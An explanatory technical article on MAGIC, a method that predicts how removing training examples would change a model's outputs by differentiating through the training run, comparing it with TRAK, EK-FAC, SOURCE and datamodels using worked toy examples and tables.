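# MAGIC: attributing a model's outputs to its training data by differentiating through training

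## What MAGIC predicts and how a prediction is scored

Training data attribution is the study of how a machine-learning model's behaviour depends on the examples it learned from. The practical question is what the model would have done if certain examples had been missing from its training set. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) gives the case of an artist whose work was in the training data of a model that later generates something similar. The similarity may be a coincidence. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without the artist's work, which is expensive to do once and infeasible to do for every artist who might ask.

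MAGIC predicts the outcome of that retraining without doing it. Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom introduced the method in *MAGIC* (April 2025), from work they did at MIT. When they removed a random 1% of a small image classifier's training images, their predictions of its losses on test images had a rank correlation of 0.96 with the losses they measured after retraining, while earlier methods reached 0.25.

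### Data weights and the output function

MAGIC represents a training set as a list of data weights, one for each of the n training examples. The weight wᵢ multiplies the loss of example i during training. A weight of 1 counts the example as in normal training, 0 removes it, and 0.5 halves its contribution to the loss.

The learning algorithm A takes the list of weights w and returns a trained model. Everything else about the set-up (architecture, optimiser, learning rate) counts as part of A. A measurement φ then takes the trained model and returns one number, usually its loss on one test example. That number is the query, the output to be explained. Chaining the two steps gives the output function:

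f(w) = φ(A(w))

In Ilyas and Engstrom's linear regression example, A finds the parameters θ that minimise the weighted squared error, Σ wᵢ(θ·xᵢ − yᵢ)², and φ is the squared error on a test point, (θ·x_test − y_test)².

The later steps use a small example in which every x equals 1, so the model is a single number θ and the best θ is the weighted average of the training values. The training values are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and the test value is 5. With all weights at 1, θ is 3 and the test loss is (3 − 5)² = 4. Removing the 6 lowers θ to 2 and raises the loss to (2 − 5)² = 9.

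In this example, we can compute f(w) by hand for any w, but for a neural network, each new w requires another training run. Attribution in this framework therefore means finding a second function, f̂, that is quick to evaluate and closely approximates f.

### One gradient for every subset

MAGIC's f̂ is a first-order Taylor expansion around normal training. Writing **1** for the list in which every weight is 1:

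f̂(w) = f(**1**) + ∇f(**1**)·(w − **1**)

The term f(**1**) is the query's value on the existing model. The gradient ∇f(**1**), which statisticians call the influence function, is a list of n numbers, one per training example. Its i-th entry is the rate at which the query's value changes as the weight on example i moves away from 1.

Removing a subset S changes the weights of its examples from 1 to 0 and leaves the other weights unchanged. The predicted change in the query is then minus the sum of the gradient entries for the examples in S. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* that the gradient does not depend on S, so one gradient is enough to make a prediction for every possible subset. Once the gradient is computed, each prediction takes a few additions.

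In the toy regression, the gradient is (2, 1, 0, −3) for the training values 1, 2, 3 and 6. A positive entry means that giving the example more weight raises the test loss, so the example is harmful and removing it should lower the loss. Examples with negative entries are helpful. The predictions for dropping one value at a time compare with the truth as follows.

| Value dropped | Predicted test loss | Actual test loss |
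|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.78 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 7 | 9 |

If both the 1 and the 2 are dropped, the predicted loss is 4 − 2 − 1 = 1, and the true loss is 0.25. These errors are large because removing a quarter or half of the data is a big step away from **1**, and f is nonlinear. On real training sets, Ilyas and Engstrom found that predictions were near-perfect when 1% of the data was removed but had become worse at 20%, for the same reason.

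Adding up individual effects also assumes that the effect of removing a set of examples is roughly the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) state this assumption explicitly in *Bergson*, a paper on an open-source attribution library. It can fail when a set contains two near-copies of one example, because removing either changes little while the other remains, but removing both may change a lot.

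How hard the gradient is to get depends on the learning problem. Suppose the loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point that training reaches. At that point the weighted gradients of the examples' losses sum to zero. If wᵢ changes slightly, θ has to move so that the sum stays at zero, and solving for the movement gives

∂f/∂wᵢ = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. Linear regression fits this description exactly. For logistic regression statisticians have long had a similar formula, which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, use as the starting point of their own attribution method.

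Deep learning has no such formula. A neural network's loss has many low points, training usually stops before reaching any of them exactly, and where it stops depends on the path it took. Earlier methods for large models approximated the gradient, but MAGIC computes it exactly by differentiating backward through every step of the training run.

### One run or the average of many

So far A has been a function, with the same weights always giving the same model. But ordinary training uses random initial parameters and a random example order, so two runs on identical data end in different models.

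*Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) compared the variance in a test output caused by training randomness with the variance caused by training on different random subsets of the data. For the median query, the ratio of the first to the second was 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. It was 3.43 for a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled photographs, so training randomness affected that model's output more than the choice of data did.

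This puts a floor under the error of any attribution method. Averaging over training randomness, Ilyas and Engstrom split the expected squared error in two:

E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + E[(f(w) − E[f(w)])²]

The first term is the gap between the prediction and the average outcome, and a better method can close it. The second is the variance of the outcome, which no method can reduce because it does not depend on f̂. (The cross term vanishes because f(w) − E[f(w)] averages to zero.) At best, a method can predict the average result of training from scratch, which is a property of the learning algorithm and gives little information about any one model.

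Ilyas and Engstrom change the target by fixing the initial parameters, the data order and every other random choice as part of A. Each w then has exactly one outcome, so f(w) equals its own average and the second term is zero. They call this single-model attribution. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* had already argued for attribution specific to one model, objecting that methods based on retraining give the same scores to every model that an algorithm produces.

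The counterfactual repeats the same run from the same starting state, with the same batches in the same order, but gives the loss on each removed example zero weight every time the example comes up. Chen and colleagues retrain this way to get their ground truth. Reshuffling the data would make it a different experiment, and so would deleting the examples from the data file, even if the run restarted with the old random seed. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues observe in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that, with a fixed batch size, even a tiny change in the size of the training set can shift the step at which each remaining example appears.

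MAGIC's predictions also depend on the model's state at the start of training. Ilyas and Engstrom fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model from Google, on about 300,000 instruction examples, starting from the pretrained model. Their predictions therefore cover the removal of instruction examples but not of pretraining text.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, use an even narrower counterfactual, in which an example is removed from a single update step. They also note that a little randomness remains after fixing the seed, because GPU operations and floating-point rounding can differ between runs, but they found it small compared with the total error.

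Researchers disagree about whether the single run is the right target. Gunn calls the single-run definition both more useful and more demanding than the usual one. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prefer to predict the whole distribution of models that training could produce. They argue that training can be chaotic even with every random choice fixed, so that a small change in the data alters the run in ways a local prediction cannot capture. They also tested both approaches by removing 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images that influence scores marked as harmful. Choosing the images by their average score over ten seeds improved test accuracy more than choosing them separately for each seed.

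The chaos argument is a valid objection to fixed-seed attribution in general, and it is why MAGIC needs a training recipe whose outcome responds smoothly to the data weights. The pruning experiment is weaker evidence against MAGIC because it used approximate influence functions, but it does support averaging when the aim is to choose data for future runs. Someone investigating a model already in use wants the single-run answer, but Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) stress in *MathaMAGICal* that a score describes only the run that produced it. In their experiments, the rankings of individual blocks of text did not carry over to other seeds.

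Ilyas and Engstrom point out that if a method perfectly predicts individual models, averaging its predictions over many seeds also perfectly predicts the training algorithm's average behaviour, which is the usual target of prediction. But a method could get every average right and still be wrong about each particular model. Averaging requires a separate training run and gradient for each seed.

### The linear datamodeling score

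Ilyas and Engstrom use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues defined two years earlier, to measure how well predictions match actual results. The score for one query is calculated as follows.

1. Choose a fraction of the training set to drop, such as 1%, and draw many random subsets that each leave out that fraction. Write each subset as a list of weights, 0 for a dropped example and 1 for the rest.
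2. Retrain the model with each list of weights and record the query's actual value, f(w).
3. Compute the predicted value f̂(w) for the same lists.
4. Rank the subsets by predicted value and again by actual value, and take the correlation between the two sets of ranks (the Spearman correlation).

The average over all queries is the method's LDS. A score of 1 means the predictions put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 is the score expected by chance. Step 2 takes the most compute. Chen and colleagues used 300 retrained models and Quirke and colleagues used 400, although the same models can be used for every query. Park and colleagues' original version adds up the scores of the examples kept in the subset, whereas Chen and colleagues subtract the scores of those removed. Both versions rank the subsets identically because the scores of the full training set have a fixed total.

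The score is calculated only from ranks, so the size of the predicted effects doesn't affect it. In the toy regression, the four predictions, 2, 3, 4 and 7, are in the same order as the true losses, so the LDS is a perfect 1, even though dropping the 6 raises the loss by 5 rather than the predicted 3. Multiplying every predicted change by a thousand would still give an LDS of 1.

This happens in practice. Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale the predictions of two rival methods, TRAK and EK-FAC, to plot them beside the true losses, because the raw values were of the wrong order of magnitude. They plotted MAGIC's predictions without rescaling.

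Pearson correlation, like Spearman, stays the same when all predictions are multiplied by the same positive factor, so neither can reveal a scaling error. Quirke and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.983 and a Pearson correlation of 0.979 for their own implementation of MAGIC on GPT-2. Anyone who needs to know how much a loss would change, and not just which removal would change it most, has to compare predicted and measured changes directly.

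The LDS also evaluates only additive scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution (2026)* describes a nonlinear predictor that is exactly right about every subset, but whose individual scores add up to the same total for each one. The LDS is then undefined, because identical totals can't be ranked. This problem doesn't affect MAGIC, whose predictions are sums by construction. The random draws in step 1 are a more serious restriction. Gunn warns that random removals may not represent important uses such as removing many closely related examples, and an artist's collected work is such a set.

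Two papers can also report an LDS against different targets. In the standard version, the actual value in step 2 is an average over several seeds, which estimates the algorithm's expected output. Ilyas and Engstrom instead retrain once per subset with the randomness fixed. The effect on the score can be large, because the training noise left after averaging lowers the standard score even when the predictions are perfect. According to Vary and colleagues, this noise divides the Pearson version of the score by √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the noise-to-signal ratio and R is the number of seeds per subset. At their CIFAR-10 ratio of 3.43, a perfect predictor of the expected output would score about 0.48 with one seed per subset and 0.77 with five. The fixed-run version doesn't have this limit, so the choice of target can account for part of the gap between a MAGIC score of 0.96 and an older method's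 published LDS.

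## Computing the scores: a smooth training run and a backward pass through it

MAGIC computes its gradient by differentiating backward through the training run. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025), which appeared a month before MAGIC, introduced most of the technique. It showed how to compute metagradients for large models. A metagradient is a gradient taken through the whole training process with respect to a choice made before training, such as the learning rate. When that choice is the data weights, the metagradient is the influence function.

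### Why ordinary training recipes fail

Single-model attribution already makes training deterministic by fixing every random choice. The backward pass also depends on this, because it re-runs parts of training and must reach the same states as the original run.

Determinism alone is not enough. When Engstrom and colleagues differentiated through standard training routines, the metagradients were often infinite and generally of little use for improving the training set-up.

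Infinite values can arise because the effect of an early change on the final model is a product with one factor per training step. Each factor is how much that step stretches or shrinks a small difference in the parameters. If every step doubled the difference, the product after 128 steps would exceed the largest number that 32-bit floating-point arithmetic can hold.

A finite metagradient can be useless too. To illustrate this, Ilyas and Engstrom compare the effects on the query of raising one example's weight by a small amount ε and by 2ε. In a smooth training run, the second change is about twice the first. In an erratic run, it may bear no relation to the first. The slope at a weight of 1 then holds only for tiny changes in weight, so even a correct gradient doesn't predict the effect of removing the example, which lowers its weight to 0. They also note that for many non-smooth routines,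 no method that adds up per-example scores can predict well, which rules out nearly every known attribution method.

The mathematical version of the requirement is that the gradient must not change too fast. A function f is β-smooth at a point z if, for every other point z′,

‖∇f(z) − ∇f(z′)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖

Engstrom and colleagues call a training recipe metasmooth when its outcome behaves this way as a function of the choices made before training.

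### Testing a recipe with three training runs

Nobody can check that inequality at every z′, and even with a partial check, it would be hard to tell an erratic recipe from a bug in the gradient code. Engstrom and colleagues therefore designed a test that uses no metagradients. Applied to data weights, the test works as follows.

1. Choose a random direction v, with one entry per training example, and a small step h.
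2. Train three models with the weights **1**, **1** + hv and **1** + 2hv, keeping everything else the same. Call their parameters θ⁰, θ¹ and θ².
3. For each parameter j, check whether it moved in the same direction from the first model to the second as from the second to the third. Agreement counts as 1 and disagreement as −1.
4. Average these values over all parameters, giving each one a weight of dⱼ = |θ²ⱼ − θ⁰ⱼ|, the distance it moved overall.

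As a formula, the empirical metasmoothness is

Ŝ = Σⱼ dⱼ · sign(θ¹ⱼ − θ⁰ⱼ) · sign(θ²ⱼ − θ¹ⱼ) / Σⱼ dⱼ

The score always lies between −1 and 1. Suppose a model has two parameters. One goes from 1.00 to 1.02 to 1.04, so its two moves are in the same direction and its weight is 0.04. The other goes from 0.50 to 0.53 and back to 0.51, so its moves are in opposite directions and its weight is 0.01. The score is (0.04 − 0.01)/0.05 = 0.6.

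The test uses the model's parameters and not any particular query, so one result covers every query. Engstrom and colleagues ran it on ResNet-9, a small image classifier, varying the pixels of 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images instead of the data weights. Recipes with higher scores also had more useful metagradients, in that following them uphill changed the validation loss by more.

The test checks only one direction from one starting point, and it gives no weight to a parameter that moves and then returns to its starting value. A low score is therefore stronger evidence that a training recipe is unsuitable than a high score is that it is suitable. Quirke and colleagues' Bergson library includes a command that estimates metasmoothness, so checking a language-model run no longer requires new code.

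### Changes that make training smoother

Engstrom and colleagues try combinations of modifications from a fixed set and keep the one with the best smoothness score. For ResNet-9, larger batches and wider networks affected smoothness. It was crucial to put batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's values using their average and spread over the batch, before the nonlinearity instead of after it, and to scale down the final layer's output.

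They also replaced max pooling with average pooling. Max pooling passes on only the largest of several neighbouring values, so a tiny change can switch which value it passes on.

| Setting for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | Engstrom and colleagues | Ilyas and Engstrom |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 250 | 1,000 |
| Width multiplier | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Final-layer scale | 0.125 | 0.04 |
| Pooling | average | log-sum-exp (a smooth maximum) |

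For transformers, *MAGIC Attribution*, a page in the Bergson library's documentation, also lists clipping large gradients, tuning the weight decay and normalising the queries and keys inside the attention layers. Many of these measures amount to finding and removing spikes in the training loss.

Language models usually train with the Adam optimiser, which needs a change of its own. For each parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradients g and a running average v of their squares. It then moves the parameter by m divided by the square root of v. Leaving out weight decay and the correction for the first few steps, the update with the extra constant ε_root is

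m_{t+1} = β₁m_t + (1 − β₁)g_t

v_{t+1} = β₂v_t + (1 − β₂)g_t²

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η_t · m_{t+1} / (√(v_{t+1} + ε_root) + ε)

(Anyone implementing MAGIC should use this form and not the update in Ilyas and Engstrom's paper, where m and v have changed places.)

Ordinary Adam adds ε only outside the square root, which prevents division by zero. But the backward pass also needs the slope of √v, which is 1/(2√v) and grows without bound as v approaches zero. Adding ε_root inside the root limits the slope to 1/(2√ε_root), or 500 when ε_root is 10⁻⁶.

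The right value of ε_root varies widely. Ilyas and Engstrom used 10⁻⁶ for Gemma-2B and 10⁻⁸ for GPT-2, whereas Quirke and colleagues, who call the setting sensitive, used 10⁻⁶ for GPT-2. Engstrom and colleagues used 10⁻¹⁷ for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They found that a much larger ε_root made training non-smooth again, as did a maximum learning rate that was much too high or too low. They chose the two settings together, using the smoothness test.

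The right value of ε_root also depends on how the code scales the loss. This scaling barely affects ordinary Adam, because multiplying every gradient by a constant scales m and √v by the same factor. But dividing the loss by a batch size of 64 makes v 4,096 times smaller, so the same ε_root becomes 4,096 times larger relative to v. Copying a value from another recipe is therefore only safe if the loss has the same scale.

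Making training smooth can reduce accuracy only slightly. Trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images, Engstrom and colleagues' smooth recipe reached 92.4% test accuracy, against 92.8% for the standard version. The smoothest of all the recipes they tried were close to the highest accuracy, though the most accurate recipes were not always smooth. The 0.4-point gap does not hold for every smooth recipe, since Chen and colleagues reached only 89.88% with a more recent one for ResNet-9, despite training on all 50,000 images.

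Another drawback is that the scores describe the smooth run. A model already trained with an ordinary recipe has to be retrained before MAGIC can explain it, and the retrained model is slightly different. An experiment by Engstrom and colleagues gives some idea of how much carries over. They used metagradients from the smooth recipe to alter 1,000 of the 40,000 training images in a way meant to do the most damage. Accuracy fell to 78% under the smooth recipe and to 82.6% under the standard one, so the altered images hurt both models but had a weaker effect on the standard one.

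### Starting from a partly trained model

Finding a smooth recipe can take work. As a workaround, Ilyas and Engstrom train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as if it were a pretrained starting model. In their experience, this is enough to make the rest of the run smooth. This is consistent with Quirke and colleagues' warning that metasmoothness is low in the early steps of pretraining.

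However, the scores then cover only the data seen after the new starting point. An example that appears only in the first few hundred steps gets no score, even if the model learned a lot from it, and one that also appears later is scored only for its later appearances.

Fine-tuning gets this head start from pretraining, and the scores leave out the pretraining data, as with Gemma-2B. Chen and colleagues pretrained a language model for 14,000 steps and fine-tuned it for 256, and their scores cover only the fine-tuning steps.

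*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) describes a related shortcut for large training sets, which divides the run into segments and differentiates through those instead of the whole run. A gradient through one segment treats the model at the start of that segment as fixed, so it leaves out any effect an example had earlier in the run.

### The backward pass

Write s_t for the state of training before step t. It contains everything needed to continue the run: the parameters and, for Adam, the running averages m and v. Step t takes a batch B_t, adds up the weighted gradients of its examples, and updates the state:

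g_t = Σ_{i∈B_t} wᵢ∇ℓᵢ(s_t)

s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, g_t)

The data weights enter only through g_t, so each weight affects the final model through the steps whose batches contain its example, and its total effect is the sum over those steps. The backward pass accumulates this sum while tracking Δ_t, the gradient of the query with respect to the state s_t. This gradient measures how a small change to the state at step t would change the query's value once the rest of training has run.

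1. Start at the end of training with Δ_T = ∇φ(s_T), the ordinary gradient of the query on the finished model.
2. For each t from T − 1 down to 0, load the state s_t and its batch, and compute
   - β_t = ∇_w [h_t(s_t, g_t) · Δ_{t+1}], the contribution of the data weights through step t
   - Δ_t = ∇_{s_t} [h_t(s_t, g_t) · Δ_{t+1}], which carries the running gradient one step further back.
3. Add up all the β_t. The sum is the influence function, with one score per training example.

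The expression in square brackets is a single number, so ordinary automatic differentiation can compute both gradients, and it only ever has to differentiate through one training step at a time. For plain gradient descent with step size η, the two formulas become

β_{t,i} = −η ∇ℓᵢ(θ_t) · Δ_{t+1} for each example i in the batch, and 0 for the others

Δ_t = (I − ηH_t) Δ_{t+1}

where H_t is the matrix of second derivatives of the batch's loss. An example gets a negative score, meaning that it helped, if its update moved the parameters in a direction that lowers the query. The factor I − ηH_t accounts for what later steps did to that movement.

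A run with one parameter and two steps is small enough to do by hand. The parameter θ starts at 0 and the step size is 0.5. The first step uses an example with loss ½(θ − 2)², and the second uses an example with loss ½(θ − 4)². The query is ½(θ − 3)².

During training, the first loss has gradient 0 − 2 = −2, so θ moves to 1. The second has gradient 1 − 4 = −3, so θ moves to 2.5. The final query loss is ½(2.5 − 3)² = 0.125.

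Going backward:

- Δ₂ = 2.5 − 3 = −0.5.
- The second example's score is −0.5 × (−3) × (−0.5) = −0.75.
- Both losses have a second derivative of 1, so Δ₁ = (1 − 0.5 × 1) × (−0.5) = −0.25.
- The first example's score is −0.5 × (−2) × (−0.25) = −0.25.

Both examples helped. The first example's update moved θ by 1, but the second step halved that movement, because that step moves θ halfway to 4 from wherever it starts. So the calculation needs Δ₁ and not just the gradient at the end of training.

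Subtracting the scores of the removed examples from 0.125 gives the predictions.

| Removed | Predicted query | Actual query |
|---|---|---|
| First example | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Second example | 0.875 | 2 |
| Both | 1.125 | 4.5 |

The ranking is right, but the predicted changes are too small. The backward pass computed the derivatives correctly. For any weights w₁ and w₂, this run ends at θ = w₁ + 2w₂ − ½w₁w₂, and differentiating the query by hand gives the same −0.25 and −0.75. As in the toy regression, the error comes from removing so much of the data at once. Training ended at θ = 2.5, close to the query's minimum at θ = 3, where the query's slope is shallow. The removals move θ to where the slope is much steeper.

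On a real network, each backward step takes a lot of computation because it differentiates through a training step that already contains a backward pass to get the loss gradient. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that this backward pass over a backward pass takes two to three times as many operations as an ordinary one. Their code also needed 32-bit or TensorFloat-32 arithmetic and could not use the specialised software, such as FlashAttention, that speeds up normal training. Ilyas and Engstrom report that, in practice, each query takes the equivalent of three to five training runs.

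The program also has to differentiate through the optimiser's update. Bergson does this with a version of Adam that returns a new state at each step. The library can also put a weight on each token instead of each example, and the same backward pass produces a score for each token of the training text.

### Storing less by re-running more

The backward pass uses the states in reverse order, but training produces them in forward order. The simplest solution is to save every state. Applying automatic differentiation directly to the whole run would take more memory, because it also saves the intermediate results of every operation inside each step. Engstrom and colleagues note that this would take terabytes even for a toy model that recognises handwritten digits.

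Saving only the states still takes too much space for larger models. With Adam, a state holds three numbers per parameter. For the 125-million-parameter GPT-2 in 32-bit arithmetic, that comes to 1.5 GB per state, or 1.5 TB for a run of 1,000 steps.

Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, saves a few states and recomputes the others by rerunning parts of training. This is an old technique in automatic differentiation, but as far as they know, nobody had applied this form of it to metagradients. The user picks a number k, and REPLAY divides the run into k segments, saves the state at the start of each, then does the same to the last segment. With T = 1,000 steps and k = 10, it works like this.

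1. Train once to get the final model.
2. Run training again, saving the states at steps 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900.
3. Restart from step 900 and save the states at 900, 910 and so on up to 990.
4. Restart from step 990 and save each of the last ten states. Take the backward pass through them, then delete them.
5. Restart from step 980 and do the same for the ten states from there. When all the 900s are finished, go back to step 800, and continue to the beginning.

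REPLAY stores at most ten states at each of three levels at any moment, or 30 in total. Each level re-runs about 1,000 steps over the whole procedure, so the total is four passes through training, including the original run. In general, REPLAY stores about k·log_k T states and needs 1 + log_k T passes, so a smaller k reduces storage but takes more time. Every choice of k gives the same gradient, because the re-created states are identical to the originals.

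Quirke and colleagues provide REPLAY in Bergson, along with an alternative that uses less computation but more storage. During the original training run of N steps, the alternative saves a checkpoint about every √N steps. It then processes the segments between checkpoints from last to first, re-running each one once and keeping all its states in memory until the backward pass has gone through them. This is much like stopping REPLAY's recursion at an early level. Computation grows in proportion to N, and storage in proportion to √N.

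The options compare roughly as follows for the 1,000-step GPT-2 run. The passes are forward training passes and don't include the backward pass.

| Scheme | States held at once | Storage | Training passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save every state | 1,000 | 1.5 TB | 1 |
| REPLAY, k = 10 | 30 | 45 GB | 4 |
| REPLAY, k = 2 | 20 | 30 GB | 11 |
| Checkpoints every √N steps | 64 | 96 GB | 2 |

The √N scheme is Bergson's default and the better choice when there is enough storage. It re-runs √N stretches of √N steps once each, for a total of N recomputed steps, which matches the figure in Quirke and colleagues' paper. Bergson's documentation instead gives N·√N, which would make the scheme far slower than REPLAY on long runs.

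## Choosing between MAGIC, TRAK, influence-function approximations and datamodels

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for every query. Other methods avoid this. Datamodels estimate the effects of removing training examples by retraining the model thousands of times. EK-FAC, TRAK and TrackStar apply a formula at the end of training, and SOURCE compresses the backward pass into a few large steps. All of these methods give each training example a score and make predictions by adding up the scores, so we can compare them directly using the LDS.

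### Retraining on random subsets

Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 small image classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. For each query, they then fitted a linear function of the training subset S:

g(S) = b + Σ_{i∈S} cᵢ

The coefficient cᵢ is the score of example i. The predicted output was the margin, which is the network's raw score for the correct class minus its highest raw score for any other class.

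The fit has to estimate 50,000 coefficients from one noisy equation per retrained model, so it includes a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. A fit to 10,000 models with a well-chosen penalty gave better predictions than a fit to 300,000 models without a penalty.

Errors in datamodels come from fitting them to too few trained models and from the true response not being linear. The coefficients also describe an example's effect in training sets half the normal size, which can differ from its effect in the full set. Ilyas and colleagues found that datamodels fitted at different subset sizes were good at predicting the effects of different kinds of removal.

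Datamodthe predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the true margins, averaged over 100 models per subset. That correlation pools many test images, and some images have higher margins than others whatever the training subset. The LDS compares subsets within one query, so the two measures aren't comparable. Park and colleagues found that datamodels built from 5,000 CIFAR-10 models had an LDS of 0.199.

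### Using a formula at the end of training

Influence-function approximations apply the formula for convex problems, −∇φᵀH⁻¹∇ℓᵢ, to a neural network's final parameters. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) explains that the formula assumes training reached a unique best solution, and that it doesn't account for the optimiser or when each example appeared in training.

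The two-step run from the previous section shows how much this can matter. Training ended at θ = 2.5, but the total loss is lowest at θ = 3. At θ = 2.5, the query's gradient is −0.5, the two examples' gradients are 0.5 and −1.5, and H is 2. The formula gives scores of 0.125 and −0.375, whereas the exact scores are −0.25 and −0.75, so the formula gets the sign of the first score wrong. The first example helped by moving θ up from 0 early in training, but by the end a gradient step on it would move θ back down towards 2.

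For large models, H is a second source of error, because it has one entry for every pair of parameters and so has to be approximated. EK-FAC replaces it with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, a version of the curvature that is never negative for standard losses. It then approximates each layer's curvature separately, using two much smaller matrices. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has about 2.4 million weights, so its exact block of H would have 5.6 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have 10 million in total.

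TRAK instead simplifies the model by replacing the network with a linear approximation around its final parameters. This turns training into logistic regression with gradients as the inputs.

1. Train several models on random subsets of the data.
2. For each model, compute the gradient of the log-odds of the correct answer, for the query and for every training example. Multiply each gradient by a random matrix to shrink it, for example to 20,000 numbers for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10.
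3. Score example i as gᵀ(GᵀG)⁻¹gᵢ · (1 − pᵢ). Here g is the query's shrunken gradient, gᵢ is the example's, G stacks the gradients of all the training examples, and pᵢ is the probability the model gives to example i's correct label.
4. Average over the models and, for some tasks, set small scores to zero.

A positive TRAK score means that the training example helps, the opposite of a MAGIC score for a loss. TRAK's main error comes from its linear approximation, since a real network's gradients change during training. On a version of CIFAR-10 with only cats and dogs, Park and colleagues more than doubled the LDS, from 0.096 to 0.203, by averaging over five models instead of using one. Random projection also loses some information, but keeping more dimensions eventually lowered the LDS. Park and colleagues suspect that a smaller projection also suppresses noise.

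TrackStar is an influence-function method for very large training sets. It estimates curvature from products of gradients, rescales the gradients using Adam's running average of their squares, and compresses them by random projection.

### Approximating the backward pass

SOURCE, proposed by Bae and colleagues, starts from the same backward pass as MAGIC. For plain gradient descent, each backward step multiplies the running gradient by I − ηH_t. SOURCE divides training into a few segments and treats the average curvature and gradients as constant within each one. The product over a segment of K steps is then roughly exp(−ηKH), which SOURCE can compute without going through each step. Bae and colleagues mostly used three segments and six saved checkpoints.

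In a direction with curvature σ, the usual influence formula multiplies an example's gradient by 1/σ. Within a segment, SOURCE multiplies it by (1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ. With K = 100 steps and a learning rate of η = 0.1, both factors are about 1 in a steep direction with σ = 1. In a nearly flat direction with σ = 0.001, the usual factor is 1,000 but SOURCE's is about 10, because 100 small steps cannot move the parameters further. Practical influence-function code also limits the factor in flat directions, by adding a damping constant to H, but someone has to choose the constant.

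SOURCE still has errors from changes within a segment and from approximating the curvature with EK-FAC. It also averages over possible orders of the training data, whereas MAGIC follows the order the run used.

### Accuracy in direct comparisons

Ilyas and Engstrom compared MAGIC with TRAK and EK-FAC in three settings. For Gemma-2B they used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and keeps the original weights fixed. The scores are for removing a random 1% of the training data.

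| Setting | Queries | MAGIC's LDS | Earlier methods' LDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 trained on CIFAR-10 | Loss on 50 test images | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikitext | Loss on 50 test passages | near 1 | below 0.4 |
| Gemma-2B fine-tuned on instructions | Loss on 32 exam questions | 0.97 | no better than chance |

In June 2026, Quirke and colleagues, mostly from the non-profit lab EleutherAI, repeated the GPT-2 experiment with their own code. They used 50 queries and 400 retrained models, and added SOURCE and TrackStar to the comparison.

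| Method | LDS | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.983 | ±0.005 |
| SOURCE | 0.387 | ±0.039 |
| EK-FAC | 0.257 | ±0.015 |
| TrackStar | 0.184 | ±0.015 |

The replication is good evidence that MAGIC's advantage doesn't depend on the original code. It also suggests that even approximate information about the course of training is useful, since SOURCE beat EK-FAC while using the same kind of curvature estimate. TrackStar scored low partly because of compression. It kept 1,024 numbers per module of the network, while EK-FAC ran without compression.

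The fixed-run version of the linear datamodeling score (LDS) favors MAGIC, because TRAK, SOURCE and datamodels aim to predict the average over many seeds. Ilyas and Engstrom did not measure how much this contributes to the gap in scores between MAGIC and the other methods.

Testing TRAK on a target other than its own probably doesn't explain most of its shortfall. When Park and colleagues tested TRAK on its own target, averaging five models per subset, 20-model TRAK scored 0.271 on CIFAR-10. At the noise level that Vary and colleagues measured, a perfect predictor of the average would score about 0.77 in a similar test. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different training recipes, but TRAK seems to fall well short even on its own target.

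Ilyas and Engstrom did not compare MAGIC with datamodels, and MAGIC may not always be more accurate. A datamodel fitted on random halves of the training data should be well suited to predicting the effect of removing half of it. MAGIC would have to extrapolate from the full training set, and its predictions were already getting worse when 20% of the data was removed.

A method with a low LDS can still be good at finding the most important examples. Park and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on passages containing facts, then removed the passages that TRAK ranked highest for a set of questions. Accuracy on those questions fell by 34%, more than twice the drop from removing the passages that stated the facts. In a search for small sets of CIFAR-10 images whose removal would flip a prediction, TRAK scores from 100 models worked about as well as datamodels built from 50,000 models.

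### Cost and the break-even point

MAGIC takes three to five training runs per query, so its compute grows in proportion to the number of queries. TRAK and EK-FAC instead require a large, fixed amount of computation, because TRAK computes a gradient for every training example at each of its models and EK-FAC fits a curvature estimate. Ilyas and Engstrom put TRAK and EK-FAC at 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for one CIFAR-10 query, but the running time of both methods stays roughly flat as queries are added. MAGIC is therefore faster up to somewhere between about 20 and 100 queries.

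The break-even point depends heavily on how many models TRAK averages. Timings from Park and colleagues allow a rough check. They trained 5,000 CIFAR-10 models for datamodels in 2,500 minutes, or half a minute each. TRAK with 20 models took 20 minutes, as long as 40 trainings, and MAGIC could answer 8 to 13 queries in that time. The table repeats this calculation for their other experiments and for the full set of datamodels from 2022.

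| Method | Cost in training runs | MAGIC queries for the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK, 20 models, CIFAR-10 | 40 | 8–13 |
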